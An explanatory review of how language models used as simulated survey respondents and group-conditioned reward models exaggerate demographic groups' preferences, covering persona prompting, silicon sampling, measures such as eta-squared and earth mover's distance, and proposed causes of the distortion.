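# Stereotype Amplification in Learned Models of What a Demographic Group Prefers

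## Predicting preferences from group membership

Stereotype amplification occurs when a model trained on data about people makes members of a demographic group look more typical of that group than they are. It is a risk whenever someone uses a language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next) to estimate what groups such as women, Black adults or Republicans would answer or prefer. Pollsters want these estimates to test questionnaires before paying for interviews, and companies want them to test product ideas. AI developers train chatbots on predictions of which responses people will like.

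### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest method is persona prompting, which means telling a language model, without retraining it, to answer as a person with stated attributes such as age, race or party. The input is a short profile, a survey question and its answer options. For US respondents, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) listed age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party, and tested two output formats. The model had to return either the single option that this specific person would choose or a probability for every option, such as 55% in favor and 45% against. The format matters because a single answer can't express uncertainty about what the person would choose.

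Other researchers fine-tune a model on survey answers, which means giving it extra training on real polls. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled 3,362 questions, mostly from the Pew Research Center, and about 70,000 records of how a particular group had answered one of them. Their model takes in a description of a group (people who live in the South, say) and a question, and puts out a probability for each option. Training pulls those probabilities toward the shares of the real group that chose each option, by way of a penalty called the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

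$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Here $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that chose option $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ is the model's probability for it. The penalty is large when many people chose an option to which the model gave little probability, so training also accounts for people who disagree with the majority. In a test item from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), 59.4% of people in the Midwest favor the death penalty for murder and 40.6% oppose it. A model that learned only the group's most common answer would learn only "favor". By training on the full distributions, Suh and colleagues brought predictions up to 46% closer to the human answers than the best alternatives they tried.

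Reward models come from a different line of work. A reward model takes a user's request and a candidate response and outputs a number that predicts how much people would prefer the response. These scores are used to train another model, called the policy. An AI judge does a similar job with an ordinary language model and a prompt, often by picking the better of two responses. Developers can make either one predict a particular group's preferences, which makes it a group-conditioned reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the typical method, in which developers sort the people who rated the training responses into clusters, by demographics or by patterns in their preferences, and fit a separate reward to each cluster.

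To condition a judge on a user's demographics, it is enough to put a profile in the prompt. One prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) lists a user's basic demographics and some responses the user preferred earlier, and the judge must then pick the better of two new responses. It is unclear whether the profile helps. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that it could move a judge toward the group's real judgments or away from them. Leaving the profile out doesn't make a reward model neutral. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how closely a reward model matched a demographic group's opinions depended more on the model than on the group.

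An error in a reward model spreads to the policy, which learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The extreme case is preference collapse, where a trained policy almost always gives the majority-preferred response, even when only a modest majority prefers it.

### How silicon sampling began

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling, which replaces survey respondents with many answers from a language model, each prompted with a persona. They argued that a language model contains many biases, corresponding to many kinds of people, and that a suitable description in the prompt can select the right one. Most earlier writers on AI bias had treated it as a lean in one direction.

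Researchers wrote a first-person backstory for each of a set of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, using the participant's answers about race, gender, age, ideology, party and other traits. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the simulated vote for 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. Donald Trump received 47.2% of the simulated vote for 2020, compared with 41.2% among the real participants. Simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 or higher in all three elections studied, and the match was poorest among pure independents.

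Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Random Silicon Sampling* that the aim was to reproduce group-level opinion from a large enough sample, and that any one simulated answer might differ from the real person's answer. The backstories also included party and ideology, which are most of what someone needs to guess how an American voter will vote.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the real individuals with 5,441 artificial voters, drawing each of eight attributes separately from its distribution in the 2020 ANES sample, and had GPT-3.5 answer for them. Over ten runs, Joe Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas with the real combinations of attributes did slightly worse, at 55.6%. The topline, meaning the result for the whole population, was nearly right even though the attributes were drawn independently, so a good topline can't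 show that a model has the groups right. Over ten policy questions, the simulated answers were closer to the real ones for White respondents (an average divergence of 0.25, where zero is a perfect match) than for Black respondents (0.63).

The method spread anyway because a survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, as Chen and colleagues note, while a model returns what look like survey results within minutes. They describe product teams that use simulated people to decide which features to build, marketers who use them to test messages, and policy analysts who use them to gauge reactions to a plan. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, pointed to companies that were already selling synthetic participants. By 2025 Esomar, a market research industry association, had issued guidance for buyers, according to Suchecki and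 Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*.

Some commercial results are credible. Suchecki and Florès cite a test that PyMC Labs ran with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The simulated rankings of what people would buy reached about 90% of the reliability that human respondents show when they take the same survey twice. But a simulation can rank toothpastes correctly without identifying which people disagree with the ranking. A more ambitious product, the digital twin, is a simulated respondent built from one real person's attributes and earlier answers, and it is meant to represent that particular person.

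### How little a profile reveals about a person

To judge whether a model exaggerates a group's preferences, one has to know how uniform those preferences are. The usual measure is the share of variance explained by group membership, which is the part of the variation in people's answers that lies between group averages rather than among members of the same group. It ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where it is enough to predict the answer exactly.

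*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analyzed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. After allowing for differences between the texts, all the recorded information about the raters (mostly demographics, with attitudes or habits in a few datasets) explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings, and about 3% or less in half of the datasets. The regression was linear and ignored combinations of attributes, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

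In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. They also built a lookup table from real answers that predicted each person's answer as the most common one among people with the same profile. It got 58.9% of individual answers right on the US questions and 38.8% on questions from the World Values Survey, many of which have ten-point scales.

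Suchecki and Florès used a profile that included personal values, which a census form does not ask about. Among 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey from 28 countries, the profile still explained only 19.2% of the variance in answers to 15 attitude questions.

Demographics predict Americans' votes only modestly, even though much commentary treats demographic groups as blocs. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, trained statistical models on ANES surveys from 1952 to 2020 and tested them on respondents held back from training. Age, gender, race, education and income predicted 63.9% of two-party presidential votes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Adding religion, marital status, region and other details raised that to 67.4%. Demographics did not become more predictive over the decades. Hu and Collier report a much higher figure for the 2012 presidential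 vote, about 72% of variance explained, but their profile for that question included attitudes and behavior, and it is mostly people's politics that predicts their vote well.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, give good reason to think that much of the variation group membership leaves unexplained is real. Some of it is surely noise, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently next week. They trained models to predict individual raters' answers from different kinds of information and measured how much each kind reduced the error on raters not seen in training. Demographics generally gave a small and statistically insignificant gain, except on OpinionQA, a set of Pew opinion questions, where political affiliation helped a lot. A handful of the rater's own earlier answers improved prediction on all four of the large datasets,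 which would not happen if the unexplained variation were only noise. A value profile, a short written description of the rater's values, also improved prediction on all four and could serve as a remedy for stereotyping.

Group differences can be important even when membership predicts individual preferences poorly. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size favor some policy. That 20-point gap is large in politics, yet membership explains only 4% of the variance in preferences, because each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5 ($0.1^2 / 0.25 = 0.04$). In each group, two members in five disagree with the majority. A faithful model has to reproduce both the gap between the groups and the disagreement within them.

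### Ways of getting a group wrong

Four errors need separate names:

- Within-group flattening means that simulated members of a group agree with one another more than real members do.
- Gap inflation means that the simulated difference between two groups is larger than the real one.
- Gap shrinkage means that the simulated difference between two groups is smaller than the real one.
- Misportrayal means giving a group the views that outsiders attribute to it instead of the views its members report.

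If a model puts the 60% and 40% groups from the earlier example at 95% and 5%, dissenters fall from 40% of each group to 5%, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 90. Within-group flattening and gap inflation together produce a caricature, in which group membership seems to determine opinion. Membership explains 81% of the variance in the model's answers, compared with 4% in real people's answers. This is a case of over-determination, meaning that stated attributes predict the model's answers better than they predict real people's.

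Flattening doesn't have to push groups apart, though. If 60% of one group and 55% of another held the same preference, a model that predicted 95% for both would erase the gap while still leaving out most of the people who disagree. One study can therefore find that models exaggerate differences between groups while another finds that they understate them, and both can be right.

A model could give varied answers and still misportray a group's views. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, the answer dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would bring up.

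Researchers use "flattening" in two senses. Wang and colleagues use it for the loss of variety within a group, while Chen and colleagues use it for the loss of differences between groups, and report finding the opposite. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) also uses the second sense when it warns that default responses may "flatten variation across" groups, and it lists Wang's paper among its sources for that sentence. Someone who reads only the abstracts could easily conclude that these researchers contradict one another, when they have measured different things.

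Models that predict a group's preferences may caricature the group by overstating its typical position and leaving out members who disagree. If they do, it also matters whether the distortion comes from the training text, the persona prompt or the reward model, and how much of it reaches an AI system trained on their output. Any conclusion has to account for the studies in which simulated groups are too similar to one another.

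## Measuring caricature

In the earlier example, two groups of equal size support a policy at 60% and 40%. Suppose three models simulate these groups. The first estimates support at 90% and 10%, the second at 52% and 48%, and the third at 90% in both groups. Only the third gets the topline wrong, so detecting the errors in the first two requires other measures.

### How much group membership explains

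Statisticians call the share of variance explained by group membership eta-squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is one person's answer, coded as a number, $\bar y$ is the average over everyone, and $\bar y_g$ is the average in group $g$, which has $n_g$ members. Eta-squared divides the variation between groups by the total variation. With support coded as 1 and opposition as 0, it is 0.04 for the real people. In the first model, each group's average is 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5, which gives $0.4^2/0.25 = 0.64$. The second model scores 0.0016 and the third scores 0.

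Chen and colleagues subtract the human figure from the model's and call the result the stereotyping index:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

A positive index means over-determination. The first model scores +0.60. The other two score about −0.04, even though the second is off by 8 points in each group and the third by 30 points in one group and 50 in the other.

Eta-squared treats answers as numbers, which makes sense for a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" but not for options without an order. Chen and colleagues could use it on only three of their ten General Social Survey questions. For the full set they used Cramér's V, which compares the number of people in each combination of group and answer ($O$) with the number one would expect if group and answer were unrelated ($E$):

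$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

There are $N$ people, $r$ groups and $c$ answer options. V and eta-squared both run from 0 to 1, but their values aren't directly comparable. With two groups and two options, V is the square root of eta-squared, so it is 0.2 for the real people and 0.8 for the first model. V ignores the order of the options, so a model that moves a group from "agree" to "strongly agree" can score the same as one that moves it to "strongly disagree".

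### Gaps, spread and distance

The gap-inflation factor is the simulated gap divided by the real one. Values above 1 mean gap inflation, and those below 1 mean gap shrinkage. The factor is 4 for the first model, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third.

Chen and colleagues compute each gap by subtracting the lowest group's share from the highest group's share, so it has no sign. This is a weakness because a model that swapped the groups, with support at 40% and 60%, would get a perfect factor of 1, and its eta-squared and V would be perfect too. To catch this, they separately count how often the simulation puts the wrong group on top. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, keep the sign, so the swapped model would score −1.

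Ratios also become unreliable when the real gap is small. A model that turns a 1-point gap into a 4-point gap has the same factor as one that turns 20 points into 80. Wang, Shan and Ku therefore compute the ratio only where the real gap is at least 5 points and is statistically distinguishable from zero, and they report the median. This rule leaves out cases where a model simulates a difference between groups that hardly differ. Chen and colleagues count those separately, as pairs where the real gap is at most 10 points and the simulated gap is at least 25.

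A model can produce the correct gap between groups for the wrong reason. Wang, Shan and Ku gave a model eight of a real person's earlier answers and a demographic profile, which in one condition belonged to another person chosen at random. They then grouped the simulated answers in two ways, by the profile in the prompt and by the person's actual record. If more group differences appear when the answers are grouped by the profile in the prompt, the model is "label-following", meaning that its group differences depend more on the demographic label than on the individual.

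None of these measures isolates within-group flattening. The ratio of model variance to human variance can measure it, but only when computed within groups. For the 90% and 10% model, average within-group variance is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for humans, a ratio of 0.38. Over the whole population the ratio is 1, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the topline. A caricature therefore has a gap-inflation factor above 1 and a within-group variance ratio below 1.

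Earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, compares two whole answer distributions. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. Divided by the length of the scale, it is

$$\text{EMD} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k)-F_{\text{human}}(k)\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of ordered options and $F(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or a lower one. With two options it is just the difference between the two shares, so the 90% and 10% model is 0.30 away from the truth in each group.

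| Support in the two groups | Topline | Gap-inflation factor (signed) | Eta-squared | Stereotyping index | Within-group variance ratio | Average EMD within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (real) | 50% | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 4 | 0.64 | +0.60 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 52% and 48% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.0016 | −0.04 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
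| 40% and 60% | 50% | −1 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 5 | 1 | +0.96 | 0 | 0.40 |

A small distance doesn't mean that a model represents the groups accurately. A model that put both groups at 50% would be off by only 0.10 for each, less than the caricature's error, but it would show no difference between them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a real case. They asked a language model, OLMo-3.1-32B, for answer distributions without naming any country, and ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched. The score was one minus the normalized distance, averaged over questions. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread nearly evenly over the options.

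*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) also reports differences in means and standard deviations to identify the kind of error behind a distance. A difference in means shows that a model has a group's average wrong, and a difference in standard deviations shows that it has the amount of disagreement within the group wrong.

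### A false belief or an answering rule

The model with 100% and 0% support has the highest eta-squared in the table, but its underlying estimates may be exactly right. Suppose it correctly estimates support at 60% in one group and 40% in the other, but must give one answer per simulated person and always gives the group's most common answer. Everyone in the first group then supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it, so there are no dissenters and eta-squared is 1. The model with 90% and 10% support has a lower eta-squared, even though its estimates are wrong.

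A high score on single answers can come from wrong estimates of the share of a group that gives each answer, or from the rule that turns those estimates into answers. The estimates here are the shares a model gives when asked for them directly. If they are right, a developer can ask for the shares and draw answers at random from them, but random draws from wrong estimates will reproduce the error.

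Giving the modal answer is also the best strategy when a prompt asks for one specific person's answer, as Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt does. A model that always picks the majority answer makes every group look unanimous, yet in the example it is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% ($0.6^2+0.4^2$) for a model that picks at random in proportion to the true shares.

The prompt style seems to distort Chen and colleagues' index, although they argue that it doesn't because they compute the human and model figures in the same way. The same formula gives 0.04 for real answers and 1 for well-informed best guesses. Their results are still useful because they report the single-answer and distribution prompts separately, and the index is positive under both.

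Replacing each stated distribution with its average also inflates eta-squared. In the example, every member of the first group gets 0.6 and every member of the second gets 0.4, which leaves no variation within the groups and makes eta-squared 1 again. The total variance has to include the uncertainty inside each distribution. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) adds the variance of the average answers (0.01) to the average variance inside the distributions (0.24), and the score returns to 0.04.

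There is good evidence that answering rules cause much of the flattening. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions for 20 groups of Americans, defined by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 combinations, they asked it 20 times to answer as a member of the group and, separately, asked for the group's whole distribution of answers. On average, the standard deviation of the single answers was 0.423 below that of the human answers, and often all 20 were identical. The stated distributions were slightly too spread out, by 0.042, but were closer to the human distribution in 77% of cases. Single answers did better for some groups that were almost unanimous.

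*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) named the knowledge-to-simulation gap, in which a model can describe a distribution but can't produce answers that follow it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks of this kind, most general-purpose models still came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when researchers sampled their answers one at a time. But Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions, so a good score on one kind of output doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

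The modal rule is too simple an account, though. Liu and colleagues compared the distributions of answers that three models stated for a country with the probabilities the models gave each option when answering as a typical member of that country. If the models answered with the mode of the distribution they stated, the most likely option would be the same in both, but it differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The most likely options were about equally accurate either way, and the stated distributions fit human opinion better because the answering probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. This suggests that single answers are too concentrated for reasons beyond a sensible best guess, and that a stated distribution doesn't show how a model will answer.

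A cruder check counts the questions that every simulated member of a group answers the same way. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found 6 to 17 such questions per group, out of 193, with persona prompting. It found 10 with no persona in the prompt, so personas can't be the only cause of identical answers.

Random draws are only a partial fix. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The models answered 68 workplace questions for the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees. The researchers then compared three rules for turning the same probabilities into answers: rounding the average, taking the most probable option and drawing at random. For every model, random draws brought the spread of answers much closer to the human one but weakened the correlations between questions.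 The correlations fell by more than half for seven models, because each answer is drawn independently. A simulated person might then support a tax on one question and oppose it on a nearly identical one. The choice of rule changes the scores so much that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė want researchers to fix and report it before scoring.

### Whose variance to divide by

A model's answers usually have a different spread from people's answers, which can make a correct gap between groups look inflated. Suppose another model puts support at 100% and 80%. The 20-point gap matches reality, but overall support is 90% and the total variance has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09. Group membership explains $0.01/0.09$, or 11%, of the variance in the model's answers, almost three times the human figure. Dividing by the human variance instead gives $0.01/0.25$, or 4%, the same as for real people. The 11% figure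 is higher because the model's answers have two-thirds less disagreement within the groups, while the difference between the groups is unchanged.

Suchecki and Florès report both versions for everything in a persona at once. They measure $R^2$, the share of the variance in answers that a regression on all 31 attributes in the persona can predict, and convert it to human units:

$$\text{explained variance in human units} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{Var(model answers)}}{\text{Var(human answers)}}$$

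The version in human units shows how much variation the persona produces relative to the variation among people. $R^2$ alone shows how tightly the persona fixes the model's answers, and it rises if the persona has more effect or if everything else has less. The two versions rank Suchecki and Florès's two models in opposite orders, so which model looks worse depends on which version a paper reports. Suchecki and Florès also report the variation that the persona doesn't explain, $(1-R^2)$ times the variance ratio, which shows the flattening directly. It is 0.32 for the 100% and 80% model and 0.96 for the real people.

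Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same problem with another common statistic, the paired $d$. They changed one field, such as education, in all 100 profiles and measured how far the answers moved. The paired $d$ divides the average shift by how much the shift varies from one respondent to the next. A nearly deterministic model shifts every respondent's answer by about the same amount, so it gets a large $d$ even if the shift is small. For education, the median $d$ was 1.06 among decision models and 0.68 among models that write text. But when measured in human standard deviations, the median shift was smaller for decision models (0.22) than for models that write text (0.32).

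### Small samples

Eta-squared is too high on average in small samples, because group averages differ by luck even where the groups don't. If answers have nothing to do with group membership, its expected value is

$$E[\eta^2] = \frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

for $k$ groups and $N$ people. With ten simulated people in each of two groups, that is 1/19, or about 0.05. A model with no group difference at all would score above the real 0.04 on average and appear to stereotype.

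The bias is worst when the two sides of a comparison have very different sample sizes. Chen and colleagues compute the human figures from full surveys with many thousands of respondents, and the model figures from about 100 respondents per question. For seven categories of political views, chance alone adds about 0.06 to the model's side, as much as many of the median index values they report (though those medians also cover groupings with fewer categories, where the bias is smaller). The bias is larger for countries. The World Values Survey covers 63 countries, and their sample from it has about 91 respondents per question. If all 63 countries appeared in such a sample, a model whose answers didn't depend on country would score 0.69 on average. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same respondents, don't remove the bias.

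The gap between the highest and lowest group has the same weakness. If 98 simulated people were split evenly into seven groups and each answered by flipping a coin, the top and bottom groups would differ by about 36 percentage points on average.

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends replacing eta-squared with one of two corrected versions, epsilon-squared or omega-squared:

$$\varepsilon^2 = 1-(1-\eta^2)\frac{N-1}{N-k}, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{(k-1)(MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}})}{SS_{\text{total}}+MS_{\text{within}}}$$

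$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the denominator of eta-squared. $MS_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between groups divided by $k-1$, and $MS_{\text{within}}$ is the variation within groups divided by $N-k$. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* points out that epsilon-squared is the same as the adjusted $R^2$ that statistical software prints for a regression on group membership. The correction is typically small, according to *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, but it matters more with many groups and few people. For 100 people in seven groups, epsilon-squared lowers a score of 0.64 only to 0.62 but lowers a score of 0.06 to zero, so the correction may remove mild over-determination while leaving extreme over-determination visible.

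Researchers can also avoid the bias by predicting the answers of people left out of the regression, as Suchecki and Florès did. Chance patterns among the people used to fit the regression don't help predict the answers of the others.

### Caricature in free text

Essays and forum comments have no answer options to count, so *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed two tests for caricature in such text and applied both to GPT-4, then the leading model. The paper defines a caricature as text that exaggerates what sets a persona apart instead of responding to the topic. Caricature in this sense is related to flattening and gap inflation but distinct from both.

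The first test, individuation, checks whether the persona makes any difference to the text. GPT-4 wrote 100 comments on a topic as, say, a nonbinary person, and 100 on the same topic as "a person". A classifier trained on 80% of the comments then tried to tell the two kinds apart in the other 20%. If the classifier does no better than chance, the text can't be a caricature. Doing better than chance doesn't prove that the text is one, since people from different groups may really have different things to say.

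The second test, exaggeration, places the text on a line between two poles. Words typical of the persona when the prompt gives no topic define one pole, and words typical of the topic when the prompt gives no persona define the other. The score is

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{p,t}-s_{t}}{s_{p}-s_{t}}$$

where $s$ is the average similarity of a set of texts to the persona end of the line. The subscript $p,t$ stands for the persona writing on the topic, $t$ for "a person" writing on the topic, and $p$ for the persona writing on nothing in particular. At 0 the comments read like anyone's comments on the topic. At 1 they read as if the prompt had named only the persona.

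Cheng and colleagues used 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. The classifier beat chance for every persona. In the interview setting its accuracy was above 95% for all of them, so they could be ranked there by exaggeration but not by individuation. Nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings, and men and women were generally among the least. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary people wrote about issues related to their identity, while the simulated "person" wrote about the topic itself.

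A simulation can score low and still stereotype. The simulated woman's comments scored low, yet when given no topic, she praised her new vacuum cleaner. A more basic limit is that both tests compare GPT-4's text only with other GPT-4 text. Without comments from real nonbinary people, the tests can't show how much of the difference is exaggeration and how much accurately reflects what they would write.

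## Where the exaggeration comes from

A model's exaggerated picture of a group can come from the text it was first trained on, the later training that turns it into a chatbot, or the prompt that tells it whose answer to give. These causes can work together, but they lead to different errors, so the evidence favors some over others.

### Writing about a group and writing by its members

A language model learns about women or Republicans mostly from online text, and most online text carries no label describing its author. Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to these missing labels. A blind man who posts about his taxes or his football team rarely mentions that he is blind, so nothing in the training data ties his opinions to the word "blind". The word appears where people discuss blindness, and those writers may just as well be sighted. When a user asks for a blind person's perspective,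 the prompt contains the same word, so the model draws on those discussions. This would explain why GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a blind person, mentioned being unable to see crowds.

Outsiders write more about some groups than about others. White Americans rarely remark on their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, but other people do. Outsiders also often write about nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues compared models with human participants and found some of the most consistent misportrayal in these three groups. They proposed outsiders' writing as the explanation after seeing the results, so the pattern isn't an independent test of it.

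A better test replaces the label with a name. Online text often comes with its author's name, so if the problem is that the text doesn't identify its author's demographic group, "Darnell Pierre" should work better in a prompt than "a Black man". In all four models that Wang and colleagues tried, names usually brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups had written. Names helped less for White men and White women. These results fit the argument, but it still rests on how people usually write, not on a count of who wrote the training text.

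Text written by a group's own members can also mislead a model, because some people have far more opportunity than others to publish their opinions, and some opinions spread further. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) call this the biased-sample hypothesis in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. For example, Republicans who post about politics every day are probably not typical Republicans, but a model learns more from them than from those who never post.

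If skewed text were the main problem, a model's estimates of group opinion should be badly wrong even when a prompt asks for them directly. Gong and colleagues' results for stated distributions show that they often aren't. Skewed text therefore explains misportrayal well but does little to explain why dissenters are missing.

### Overweighting what sets a group apart

Human writers stereotype too, and a model may learn to do it from them. In an influential 2016 account, the economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer argued that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere. For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so red hair seems typical of the Irish even though most of them don't have it. *Examining the Alignment of Large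 Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied this account to language models.

The representativeness of an answer $a$ for group $G$, compared with another group $G'$, is the ratio of its shares in the two groups:

$$R(a)=\frac{P(a\mid G)}{P(a\mid G')}$$

Suppose again that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. In the first group, support has a representativeness of $0.6/0.4=1.5$ and opposition has $0.4/0.6\approx 0.67$. A simple version of the account multiplies each share by its representativeness and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

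$$\frac{0.6\times 1.5}{0.6\times 1.5+0.4\times 0.67}\approx 0.77$$

Support rises from 60% to about 77% in the first group and falls from 40% to about 23% in the second. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to about 54, and the share of dissenters in each group falls from 40% to about 23%. The result still caricatures both groups, though less severely than the 95% and 5% example.

When two groups don't differ, every ratio is 1 and the account predicts no exaggeration, so it can't explain why a model would invent a difference between groups that hold the same opinions. The account also works less well for questions on which both groups lean the same way. If real support is 90% and 80%, the calculation gives 95% and 64%, which makes the second group look more divided than it is. Representativeness therefore makes a group look more uniform only when the group's majority answer is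 more common there than in the comparison group.

Jeoung and colleagues tested the account on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, nine of them with seven-point scales. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on each scale, and respondents had also said where they thought each party stood. Six language models then placed the parties, with 20 runs for each question. Exaggeration is the $\gamma$ in

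$$\text{predicted}_R=\text{real}_R+\gamma\,(\text{real}_R-\text{real}_D)$$

where $\text{real}_R$ and $\text{real}_D$ are the average positions of Republicans and Democrats. At zero the prediction is correct, and at 1 it overshoots the Republicans' real position by the full distance between the parties. The average was 0.44 for people and ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) to 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini) for the models.

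On a health insurance question where 7 means leaving it entirely to private insurers, Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 and Democrats at 3.1. Survey respondents placed the parties at 5.1 and 2.9, while GPT-3.5 placed them at 6.9 and 2.3. Averaged over all ten questions, the gap between the parties was about 1.1 points in self-placements, 1.5 in respondents' guesses and 3.4 in GPT-3.5's guesses.

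The question on women's rights distorts the averages of $\gamma$. Republicans and Democrats differ on it by only 0.27 points, so a small error produces a huge ratio. Without that question, the human average falls from 0.44 to about 0.13, and GPT-4's rises from about 0.9 to 1.0. The difference between people and GPT-4 is therefore larger than it appears from the published averages.

A more serious weakness of the benchmark is that the models placed the Republican Party, whereas the real figures come from Republicans placing themselves. A party's politicians can hold more extreme positions than its voters, so part of the apparent exaggeration may be an accurate description of the politicians. The human guesses are a better comparison because those respondents also placed the party. But the survey file reaches back to 1948, and for much of that time the parties were closer together than they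 are in the recent text that models mostly learn from. It seems safe to conclude that models exaggerate real party differences, but not to say how much more they do so than people.

A positive $\gamma$ doesn't show that representativeness is the cause, because other mechanisms could exaggerate the same differences. Jeoung and colleagues provide some more specific evidence. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer is 4, the middle of the scale, but the most representative is 6, which is 2.4 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 is both the most common Republican answer and the most representative. If representativeness matters, models should overshoot more on defense, and all four models compared did. GPT-3.5 overshot the Republicans' real average by 2.0 points on defense and 0.9 on ideology, even though the real party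 gap is smaller on defense. This is encouraging for the account, but it involves only two questions. When Jeoung and colleagues related overshoot to representativeness across all ten questions, two of the six models showed a negative relationship for Republican positions.

### What training rewards

Flattening doesn't require a distorted picture of the group. Li and colleagues propose the accuracy-optimization hypothesis, under which a model gives the modal answer because training has rewarded it for being right. Suppose that a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$, and that the model gives opinion $i$ with probability $q_i$. The chance that the model's answer matches a random member's is

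$$\sum_i p_i q_i \;\le\; p_1\sum_i q_i \;=\; p_1$$

where $p_1$ is the share that holds the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum only if it gives the most common opinion every time. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about flattening, that training rewards a model for the likelier text and so discourages a wide range of answers.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe the reward in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. There the penalty is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 60% of the relevant passages express support and 40% express opposition, the average penalty is

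$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the model's probability of support. The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when $q$ is exactly 0.6. At $q=0.95$ it is 1.23, because the model pays heavily for each passage that expresses opposition. Pretraining therefore pushes a model toward the real shares in its text and away from the modal answer. The hypothesis is more plausible for later stages of training, in which people or a reward model score one finished answer at a time. It also describes a model that a researcher runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable option every time.

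The modal rule and the representativeness account give quite different predictions for the same real opinions:

| Real support in the two groups | If representativeness distorts the shares | If the model always gives the modal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 77% and 23% | 100% and 0% |
| 60% and 55% | 65% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| 90% and 80% | 95% and 64% | 100% and 100% |

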